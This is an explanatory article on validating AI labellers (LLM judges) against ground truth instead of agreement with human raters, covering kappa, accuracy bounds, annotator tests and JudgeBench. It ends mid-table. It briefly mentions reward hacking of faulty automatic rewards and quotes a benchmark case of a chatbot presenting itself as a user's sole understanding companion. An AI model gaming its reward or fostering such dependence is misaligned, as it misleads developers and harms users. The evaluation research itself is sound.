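# Validating AI labellers against ground truth instead of human agreement

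## AI labellers and the usual way of checking them

An AI labeller is a model that marks, scores or chooses between outputs, usually those of other language models. Much of the literature calls it an LLM (large language model) judge, while the Google paper *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "AI labeler". Labellers spread because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

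The saving is worth having only if the labels are right often enough for the purpose. Validating a labeller means finding out how often its labels are right. Most researchers do this by comparing them with labels from people, but the comparison is unreliable wherever the people are mistaken.

### What a labeller produces

An AI labeller can choose between outputs, score them, or mark them pass or fail. For a choice, it receives two outputs and picks the better one. Lee and colleagues used Reddit posts with two candidate summaries each. The prompt contained instructions, the post and both summaries, and ended with a line for the preferred response. They based the label on the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token, so a label might be 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other. They ran every pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results, because the order alone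 can affect the choice.

A score rates one output by itself. For the same post, the labeller would receive a single summary and rate it from 1 to 10. If it put half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score would be 7.5. (Lee and colleagues computed this weighted mean and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1.)

For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment in their users, uses a pass or fail mark. The labeller receives the user's message, the chatbot's reply and one rule, and returns either "violation" or "no violation". One rule forbids a chatbot to present itself as a replacement for human connection. The paper prints a reply in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 presents itself as the one person who understands the user's work.

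Developers use such labels in training and in evaluation. In preference training, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the labeller's choices are used to train a reward model, which learns to predict which output the labeller would pick. Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers can also use a labeller's score directly as the reward, without a reward model. Pass and fail marks must first be combined into a score. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give each criterion a weight, sum the weights of the criteria that the response meets, and divide by the total of the positive weights. In each case, a wrong label rewards the wrong behaviour, and the damage depends on the kind of error. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi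 (2026) found that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse.

In evaluation, labelling errors carry into the published figures. Huang and colleagues had models from three companies label the same chatbot responses. Under a rule against engagement hooks (tactics that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 79.3% of the responses and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 49.3%. The two therefore disagreed on at least three responses in ten, and if the rule has a right answer, one of them was wrong each time. The overall ranking of the chatbots hardly changed with the labeller, so the choice of labeller matters little for finding the best chatbot but a lot for estimating the violation rate.

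### Comparing the labeller with people

In the usual check, at least two people independently label a sample of the items that the AI labeller will mark. Researchers compute the share of items on which the labeller and the people give the same label, and compare it with the agreement among the people. If the two figures are close, they accept the labeller, because they would have been content with one more human rater and the labeller seems to do about as well as one.

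Huang and colleagues followed this procedure for the EUDAIMONIA benchmark. They recruited six annotators, split 90 chatbot responses into three groups of 30 and gave each group to two annotators. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same mark as an annotator in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and the annotators gave the same mark as each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and used it to mark the responses of all 26 models in the benchmark.

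The labeller did less well in a second check, which used 20 new responses for each of nine rules. The figures were 82.2% for the labeller and 86.7% among the annotators. On the rule against flattery, they were 70.0% and 90.0%. So the labeller's average can be close to the human one even when it falls well short on a particular rule.

There is no agreed standard for how close a labeller's agreement with people must come to people's agreement with each other. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of 200 marks, and the labeller agreed with them on 89.5% and 87.0%. The gap is wider than in either of the EUDAIMONIA checks, but *BLUEX v2* also accepts its labeller. It calls the human figure the "practical ceiling", a description that fits the aim of matching people better than the aim of labelling correctly.

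### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement has a simpler fault: some of it would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Suppose a person and an AI labeller mark the same 100 answers, and each passes 80. They both pass 70 and both fail 10, so they agree on 80% of the answers. If each had passed 80 answers at random, both would have passed a given answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would have failed it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same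 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

The correction matters most when one label is common. A labeller that passes every answer also agrees with this person 80% of the time. Its chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is zero.

By a widely used convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", those up to 0.60 as "moderate", those up to 0.80 as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect". The first EUDAIMONIA check gave 0.71 between labeller and annotators and 0.76 among the annotators. The choice of statistic can decide whether a labeller passes. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, a study of machine-written disaster reports, Kumar (2026) planned to accept a labeller that reached 0.7 agreement on 100 hand-marked items, but did not name the statistic in the plan. All four labellers reached 0.7 on raw agreement, but only one did on kappa.

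*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) turned this check into a formal test. Three annotators scored each of 1,994 answers, and the mean kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.801. Han and colleagues then tried 54 models on the same task. They first required a model's scores to correlate with the human average at 0.80 or better, and 36 models met this requirement. But a labeller that marks everything slightly too low can correlate almost perfectly with people and still seldom give the same mark. So they also required the model's mean kappa with the three annotators to be no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' mean kappa with one another. Twenty-seven models passed. Four of these were more than one standard deviation above the annotators' mean, agreeing with the people more than the people agreed among themselves. Han and colleagues could not say whether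 these four had better judgement or were oversimplifying the task, which agreement figures alone cannot show.

Papers also differ in which human labels they compare the model with. Han and colleagues compared each model with one annotator at a time, just as they compared the annotators with each other. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, compared their labellers with the majority vote of five experts. They got kappas from 0.77 to 0.84 and noted that these fell within the range for pairs of experts. A majority vote usually removes some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single expert, and the comparison probably favours the labeller slightly.

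### How far raw agreement overstates quality

The largest audit of the practice is Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 21 labellers from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026, on three standard test sets. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of chat answers, in which people named a winner or a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs with labels for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer. On every set, every labeller's raw agreement was higher than its kappa. Four of the 21 give an idea of the spread (raw agreement first, then kappa):

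| Labeller | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 / 0.511 | 0.964 / 0.841 | 0.956 / 0.898 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.836 / 0.457 | 0.812 / 0.606 | 0.940 / 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 / 0.465 | 0.664 / 0.283 | 0.892 / 0.769 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 / 0.406 | 0.645 / 0.289 | 0.829 / 0.616 |
| Mean gap, all 21 | 38.6 points | 23.7 points | 10.2 points |

The 38.6-point gap on MT-Bench is the most striking but the least trustworthy. Norman and colleagues computed raw agreement only over comparisons in which people named a winner, but their kappa appears to include ties. If three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78, but the audit reports about 0.48. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from disagreement over ties, and little from chance agreement.

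In RewardBench, the chosen answer sits in a random position, so chance agreement is close to one half and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one. For GPT-5.4 that gives 0.88, and the audit found 0.879. On a set like this, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is about equal to the share of items the labeller gets wrong, so raw agreement overstates weak labellers the most. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues report gaps from 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 38.5 for Mixtral 8x22B, an older open model, although they write that the overstatement depends on the benchmark and not on the labeller.

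The labellers also ranked differently on different datasets. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels record which answer people preferred, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct. Anyone who had chosen it for its agreement with human preferences would have had a labeller that was poor at identifying correct answers.

### Reliability, validity and the reference

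Reliability is how consistently raters give the same label to the same item, whether one rater repeats the task or several do it independently. Validity is whether the labels measure what their users want them to measure. Labels that change from one run to the next cannot all be right, so validity needs some reliability, but reliable labels can still be invalid. In the audit, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its JudgeBench verdicts almost perfectly from run to run (0.979 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Yet swapping the order of the two answers, which has no bearing on which one is correct, changed its verdict on 36.7% of the items.

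The field uses the terms "reliability" and "validity" loosely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists validity as one component of reliability and measures it partly by kappa. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites Chehbouni and colleagues (2025), who use measurement theory to argue that enthusiasm for LLM judges has outpaced testing of their reliability and validity. The distinction matters for the usual check because agreement between a labeller and a person strictly measures reliability, and is evidence of validity only if the person's labels are right.

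A reference standard is the set of labels, from any source, that researchers score a labeller against. Ground truth is the correct label, regardless of what any rater believes. If three graders supply the reference standard and all miss an invalid step in a proof, the reference label is a pass but the ground truth is a fail. A labeller that catches the invalid step is then marked wrong. Papers often treat the two as the same, as Kumar did in using one person's labels as ground truth. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more careful, and describes its panel of three leading models as "a stronger reference, not ground truth". However, its evidence for the panel is that the panel agrees with human graders about as well as they agree with one another.

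Other reference standards depend less on ordinary raters being right. One uses questions whose answers can be checked with a program, a proof checker or a known solution. In expert adjudication, specialists settle the label wherever independent labels differ. In sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model mark the result.

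## Deciding whether human agreement is the right target

Agreement with people is a good target when the people are almost always right, or when the label records only what they think or want. Otherwise, it can mislead badly. For binary labels, simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### Agreement when errors are independent

Suppose every item has a correct label, either pass or fail. A person gives the correct label with probability h and the labeller gives it with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the labeller is no more likely to err on the items the person gets wrong than on the rest. The two agree when both are right, which has probability ah. They also agree when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − h), because with only two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. So:

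agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Take a person who is right 75% of the time. A perfect labeller agrees with this person on only 75% of items, because it loses a point wherever the person is wrong. A labeller that is right 90% of the time agrees on 70%, and one that is no better than the person agrees on 62.5%. These figures understate accuracy, but they do put the labellers in the right order. Anyone who knows h can also work backwards from the agreement g:

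a = (g + h − 1) / (2h − 1)

With h = 0.75 and g = 0.70, this recovers the 90%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a more general correction that allows people to err more often on one kind of item than on the other. It also requires independent errors and known human error rates.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* notes that the comparison limits the new test's measured accuracy to that of the old one, which is especially awkward when the new test is supposed to be much better. This limit also applies to an AI labeller that is better than the annotators it is compared with.

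### Agreement when errors are shared

A labeller that copies the person's label every time, mistakes included, agrees with the person on 100% of items but is right on 75%. It scores 25 points higher on agreement than the perfect labeller. Cohen's kappa does not fix this, because it gives the copying labeller a perfect score of 1.

Copying only some of the reference's errors also distorts the result. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a new test detects 80% of infections and the reference test detects 50%. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test's measured detection rate is 80%, which is correct. If their results among infected patients have a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate rises to 96%, although the true rate is still 80%.

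It is hard to defend the assumption that an AI labeller's errors are independent of errors in the reference labels. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that independence often fails when a classifier and its reference draw on the same phenomenon or process. Language models learn from human writing, and developers train many of them on human ratings as well, so they have many chances to pick up human mistakes. Some items are also harder for everyone. For example, a human grader and a model can both miss a subtle gap in a proof. Independence is even harder to defend when the reference labels come from other models. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that models share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures, and therefore allows any dependence between their errors.

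Unless the labeller's errors are independent of the person's, agreement only narrows the labeller's accuracy to a range. Suppose the person is right on 75 of 100 items and the labeller agrees with the person on 80. They are right or wrong together on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the labeller is right on all 20, it has 20 more correct labels than the person, or 95. If the person is right on all 20, the labeller has 20 fewer, or 55. The labeller's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

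The general formula follows from the same steps. Let w be the share of all items on which the two disagree and the labeller is right. They disagree on a share 1 − g, so the person alone is right on 1 − g − w. The labeller's accuracy is the person's accuracy, plus the items it wins, minus the items it loses:

a = h + w − (1 − g − w) = g + h − 1 + 2w

The labeller cannot win more items than there are disagreements (1 − g), or more than the person gets wrong (1 − h). Putting the smaller of these in for w gives the highest possible accuracy, 1 − |g − h|. At the other end, w cannot be negative, and the items on which only the person is right cannot exceed h, so w is at least 1 − g − h. Putting in the larger of 0 and 1 − g − h gives the lowest possible accuracy, |g + h − 1|. Together:

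|g + h − 1| ≤ a ≤ 1 − |g − h|

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the corresponding limits for medical tests, with separate figures for sick and healthy patients. It calls performance measured against an imperfect reference "apparent" performance.

The range depends heavily on how good the people are:

| Agreement with people | Labeller's accuracy if people are right 75% of the time | Labeller's accuracy if people are right 98% of the time |
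|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% to 85% | 58% to 62% |
| 75% | 50% to 100% | 73% to 77% |
| 80% | 55% to 95% | 78% to 82% |
| 90% | 65% to 85% | 88% to 92% |
| 100% | 75% | 98% |

Agreement with people is a good check on an AI labeller when people are right 98% of the time, because it is then within two points of the labeller's accuracy. If people are right only 75% of the time, agreement reveals little about accuracy until it is very high, and then it shows only that the labeller is about as accurate as they are. Raising agreement above 75% also lowers the highest accuracy the labeller could have. For example, tuning a labeller from 80% to 95% agreement with these people cuts its maximum accuracy from 95% to 80%.

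In the 80% row, the labeller and the person must also share errors, unless the result is due to chance in a small sample. If their errors were independent, the labeller could not agree with the person more often than the person is right (as long as the person is right more than half the time). Here it agrees 80% of the time with someone who is right 75% of the time.

In practice h is usually unknown, and agreement among the annotators gives only an upper bound on it. In the first EUDAIMONIA check, the annotators disagreed with each other in 11.1% of comparisons. If the rule has a right answer, one of the two was wrong each time, so their average accuracy was at most 94.4%. It could be far lower, because two people who agree can both be wrong. Measuring h requires a reference from outside the panel. Finding out whether the labeller or the person is more accurate requires checking only the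 items where they disagree, since the rest don't affect the difference. In the example above, settling those 20 items would show which of the two is more accurate, but not how accurate either is.

### Which people

So far "people" has meant a single rater, but different groups can rate the same outputs in quite different ways. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, tested this on SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries in which 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Narayanan had one labeller, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, rate the same summaries and correlated its scores with the average of each panel:

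| Quality | Labeller and experts | Labeller and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A researcher with only the expert ratings might accept this labeller, while one with only the crowd ratings would reject it. A stronger model would not have closed the gap between agreement with the experts and agreement with the crowd. As model size increased 64-fold across six versions of Qwen2.5, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowd ratings no better than the labeller did.

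The last column shows that the crowdworkers agreed with one another quite well, so their ratings were not random either. The averages of both panels were reliable by the usual standards. Choosing the more consistent panel would not have meant choosing the experts, because SummEval reported a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts in their first round. The experts' figure rose to 0.71 only in a second round, when they could see each other's earlier scores.

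A better reason to prefer the experts is that their ratings depended more on which system wrote the summary. The system accounted for between 18% and 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowd's, no more than chance would give. The crowd's ratings depended more on which article the summary was about. However consistent those ratings are, they are very little help in finding out which system writes the best summaries.

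This result comes from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt template. The panels also followed different protocols: the crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while the experts had a second round. The gap may come partly from how the ratings were collected, not only from who gave them. Narayanan concludes that the panels are not interchangeable, but does not claim that either is right. Narayanan also cites a 2021 study of machine translation in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently, so SummEval is probably not an isolated case.

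### The Alternative Annotator Test

The best argument for using human agreement is that someone who would otherwise hire another annotator may only need to know whether an AI labeller can take that annotator's place, not whether its labels are correct. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this.

The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. It sets one annotator aside and checks, for each item, whether that annotator's label or the labeller's is closer to the other annotators' labels. A tie counts as a win for both. If the labeller wins on 85% of items and the annotator wins on 90%, the labeller falls short by 5 points. The test allows some shortfall because the labeller is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 10 points against crowdworkers, 15 against skilled annotators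 and 20 against experts. The labeller beats the annotator if its shortfall is smaller than the margin by a statistically significant amount. The test repeats this for every annotator, corrects for the number of comparisons, and passes a labeller that beats at least half of the annotators.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompting. Results varied by question within a dataset. When rating photographs of skin lesions, for example, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Results also depended heavily on the margin. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 30 points, and nearly every model failed when it was below 5. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a labeller can pass because the annotators were weak. A pass is therefore hard to interpret without the margin and a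 description of the annotators, both of which they ask researchers to report.

Passing this test justifies using the labeller in place of another annotator from the same pool, but it does not show that the pool is right. Calderon and colleagues state that they assume correct labels are unavailable and use the annotators' collective judgement as an approximation. They also prove that, for labels chosen from a fixed list, a labeller gets the best possible score by always predicting the majority vote, including on items where the majority is wrong.

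A newer version drops the requirement that the same annotators label every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the AI's, and check whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. They ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with step-by-step prompting, and in 95 with the best prompt for each pairing.

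One of these datasets, CIFAR-10H, allows a check against the truth because its small photographs of things like cats and trucks come with established labels as well as human ones. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate labellers, but it comes from a task that people rarely get wrong, where the bounds above suggest that agreement would do well anyway. Omar and colleagues also simulated a bias shared by people and labeller, and the test still rarely passed labellers noisier than the people. Even so, they state that it cannot detect errors the two share. On a task where people are right 75% of the time, a labeller that made the same mistakes as the majority would pass easily.

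### Labels with no right answer apart from opinion

Some labels have no correct value beyond what people think. If the label records which of two replies a user would rather receive, the user's choice is the correct label. One test is whether the right label would change if everyone on the panel had given the opposite answer. If it would, human agreement is the right target. If it would stay the same, as with the validity of a proof, the panel's answers are only evidence and can be wrong.

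Preferences often rest on beliefs, which blurs the distinction between preference and fact. A patient may prefer a reply because it sounds well informed, but would reject it on learning that the dose it recommended was wrong. A label that correctly records the original preference can be a poor guide to what the patient wants, which is presumably to get better.

Even for pure preferences, someone has to decide whose preferences count. A labeller can match a pool of annotators as a whole by following its largest groups. In DICES-350, one of the datasets that Omar and colleagues used, people of different ages, races, genders and levels of education rated the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test when the annotators formed a single pool. When Omar and colleagues required a pass within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed, and the other three failed with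 the Latinx annotators.

A single rater can also see more than one answer as right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the instructions are vague or context is missing, so that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for the same comment. Most rating tasks make people choose one label, so the data doesn't record that they saw both as right.

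Suppose half the raters mark a comment as toxic and half mark it as not toxic. Each half may be sure of its label, or all the raters may think either label would do and have picked one at random. The recorded labels are the same in both cases, but a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to know which is true, because half the raters would accept "toxic" in the first case and all of them would in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the full set of acceptable answers from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit.

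Making raters choose a single answer can change which labeller looks best. In a toxicity example from Guerdan and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small second to last when scored on agreement with forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when the models were scored against all the answers raters would have accepted, and Claude's filtering decisions were about 30% less consistent with human ones than Mistral Small's. However, the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to model which other answers people would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. The example therefore shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do. In any case, researchers can address the problem with little effort by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use, or by asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable.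 Where forced choices already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, object more broadly to the common practice of treating the median or mean of several ratings as the correct one. The raters may have held conflicting and equally defensible views, so they call this practice the "ground-truth illusion". They looked at three software engineering benchmarks in which people rated code summaries, commit messages (programmers' notes on what they changed and why) and code readability. The raters disagreed noticeably on more than a third of the items for every quality they rated. On almost half of the commit messages, the six raters' scores were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

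On such contested items, a labeller can appear to beat people, partly because studies often compare the labeller with the median human score but compare people with one another's noisier individual scores. When He and colleagues instead compared each person with the median of the others, the best labeller from each original study scored below the human baseline overall. On contested commit messages, GPT-4's apparent lead in judging how well a message explained a change shrank. Selection also contributes, because an item counts as contested when these particular raters disagree about it, which automatically makes them look bad on it, while the labeller's scores did not affect the selection. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the labeller's place on contested code summaries, that person also appeared to beat the other humans.

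Whether a right answer exists depends on what the label is supposed to mean, not on whether raters agree. A piece of code either has a bug or doesn't, even if raters split evenly on it. For qualities such as conciseness, it is a mistake to assume there is a right answer (the ground-truth illusion), and a matter of taste is still a matter of taste when raters are unanimous. The people who define the label therefore have to decide whether it has a right answer before they collect any ratings.

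### Choosing a reference for each part of a label

Many labels mix facts with preferences. The most common example is "Which answer is better?", which should be split into separate questions about facts and preferences.

Suppose a user wants to borrow £10,000 for three years. A car dealer offers the loan for £315 a month, and the user asks a chatbot what a bank would charge at 6% a year, with interest calculated monthly on the remaining debt. Reply A gives the correct figure, £304.22, in one curt line. Reply B is friendly and explains every step, but it charges interest on the full £10,000 for all three years and gets £327.78. If 70 of 100 people shown both replies prefer B, a labeller that picks A disagrees with most of them.

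Correctness does not depend on the 100 people's judgement, so £327.78 would be wrong even if all of them had accepted it. A few lines of code can compute the right payment, and the labeller should be scored against that result.

Tone is a matter of what users like, so the reference should come from the people who will use the chatbot, and finance experts' opinions should carry no extra weight. The raters should judge tone alone, ideally with the same figure in both replies so that their ratings don't depend on the numbers. If they split 70 to 30, a good labeller should predict that split. Reducing it to a single "correct" label would falsely imply that one answer is right for all users.

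Usefulness is partly a matter of fact. The user wants to know which loan is cheaper, so researchers could show each reply to a different group of people and ask them to choose a loan. Readers of A should choose the bank, while readers who trust B will choose the dealer and pay £388 more over the three years. For this factual part of usefulness, people's choice of loan is a better reference than their opinion of the reply, because they might well find B more useful.

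If the developer still needs one overall label, someone has to decide how much each part counts. They might decide that a reply with the right figure always beats one with a wrong figure, and that tone matters only between equally correct replies. That is a choice about what the chatbot is for, which agreement data can't settle. Under this rule, the correct label for "better answer" in this case is A, regardless of what the 70 people preferred. The developer should still score the labeller separately on each part, because a labeller that matches users perfectly on tone may never detect that the interest is wrong.

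## Testing on questions with checkable answers

If a program or a known solution can determine the answer to a question, researchers can score a labeller without asking for anyone's opinion. They collect responses that they know to be right or wrong, ask the labeller to judge each one, and calculate the share it judges correctly. This share is the labeller's accuracy on those questions, provided that the answer key is right and that the label is meant to record whether the final answer is correct, but each of these conditions fails quite often.

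### Building the test

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) describe a way to turn almost any set of hard questions with known answers into a test for labellers. They took college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, logic puzzles and competition maths from LiveBench, and programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each set comes with a program that checks responses. They had GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, answer each question several times, and ran the program on every response. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right response with a wrong one for each of the rest. This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

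Both responses in a pair come from the same model so that labellers can't identify the right one by its style. If a strong model had written the right response and a weak model the wrong one, a labeller could often pick the right one just because it was better written. Labellers also tend to favour responses from their own model, which would raise the score of a labeller whose model had written more of the right ones. Using one model also makes the test harder, because questions that GPT-4o gets right only some of the time tend to produce plausible wrong responses.

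However, the test can be especially hard for the model that wrote the responses. To measure this, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a labeller, Claude was right on 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o did slightly better on its own pairs (56.6%) than on Claude's (53.9%), probably because Claude's pairs were harder for every labeller. A fair comparison of two labellers therefore needs pairs from a third model.

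The checking program can also make mistakes. The one for MMLU-Pro looks for a fixed text pattern, so it marks a correct response wrong if the answer appears in an unexpected format. A pair could then contain two correct responses, and a labeller could use the layout to identify the one marked wrong. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each response and decide whether its answer was correct regardless of format. They discarded the responses on which GPT-4o-mini and the program disagreed, and a manual check confirmed that formatting had caused the disagreements.

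The labeller is given the question and both responses but not the known answer, since checking responses against an answer is much easier than judging them without one. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and is marked correct only if it picks the right response both times, or once with a tie the other time. Under this rule, a labeller that always chose the first response would score zero, and one that tossed a coin each time would score 25%. Tan and colleagues put random guessing at 50%, which makes the weakest labellers look worse than they were. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging, scored 25.1%, about the same as coin tosses.

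### JudgeBench scores in 2025 and 2026

In the first results, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% when prompted to write its own answer first. The best labeller was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting.

The best models of 2026 score much higher. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports 93.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. These scores are averages over the two orders, which is more lenient than requiring the right choice in both, so the scoring may explain part of the rise from 80.9%. The audit by Norman and colleagues reports an even higher raw agreement of 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the kappa of 0.841 reported with it corresponds to about 92% correct on evenly split pairs, so the raw figure probably leaves some pairs out.

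Much of the improvement comes from letting the labeller reason before it answers. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 65.6% without reasoning and 84.0% when allowed about 4,000 tokens of reasoning. A labeller that passed the test with reasoning on may therefore do far worse if its owner later turns reasoning off to save money.

A test of this kind can also separate labellers that perform similarly on easier material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap model that returns a verdict and probabilities but no text. JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality and safety, but was 12 points behind on JudgeBench. In a blinded review of the 69 disputed JudgeBench items, people agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, so errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the gap. JEV did well when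 the verdict was evident from the text but fell behind when a labeller had to work it out, as in maths, code and logic.

### Unit tests and proof checkers

Labels for code usually come from unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. LiveCodeBench's automatic checker supplied the labels for JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs. A failed test shows that the program is wrong, provided the test is correct. A pass is weaker evidence, because the program may still fail on untested inputs. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) cites a study of SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, in which extra tests exposed incorrect repairs that the original tests had accepted. A labeller that correctly rejected those repairs would have been marked wrong under the original tests.

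The obvious remedy is to write more tests, especially for unusual cases such as empty or very large inputs. If a trusted solution exists, researchers can also run it and the new program on thousands of random inputs and compare their outputs.

In mathematics, a proof accepted by a checker such as Lean is about as certain as a label can be, and machine-checked proofs are also a source of very hard test cases. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. But the checker doesn't verify that the formal theorem expresses the problem people meant to solve. If the theorem accidentally assumes something impossible, such as a number that is both above 5 and below 3, anything follows from it and the checker will accept a worthless proof.

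A proof checker's rejection is harder to interpret than its acceptance. Most labellers will mark proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, which someone has to translate into a formal language before a checker can read them. If the checker rejects the translation, the mistake may be in the translation rather than the proof. "Valid" labels are therefore more reliable than "invalid" ones, whereas with unit tests a failure is more reliable than a pass.

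### Questions that the labeller cannot answer itself

Tan and colleagues also asked the labellers to solve the JudgeBench questions themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. The close match is partly a coincidence, because choosing between two responses under a strict scoring rule is a different task from finding an answer. The scores also differed widely in some subjects, such as coding, where Claude solved 88.1% of the questions but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Still, the results suggest that a labeller is unlikely to judge answers well when the questions are too hard for it to solve.

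Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) tested this directly in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions on business and finance, with worked answers that they checked carefully. Each question took about an hour to write, clean up and verify. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and collected answers to all 200 from six models, which made 1,200 responses. Three annotators marked each response, and for the finance questions these were the same professionals. A response counted as wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

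Five of the six models then served as labellers. In one task, each labeller received two responses, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. It did so with no reference answer, with its own answer to the question as the reference, or with the answer written by experts. Krumdick and colleagues split the results by whether the labeller had answered the question correctly when it was taking the test itself. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the annotators:

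| Labeller | Questions it got right: no reference / own answer / expert answer | Questions it got wrong: no reference / own answer / expert answer |
|---|---|---|
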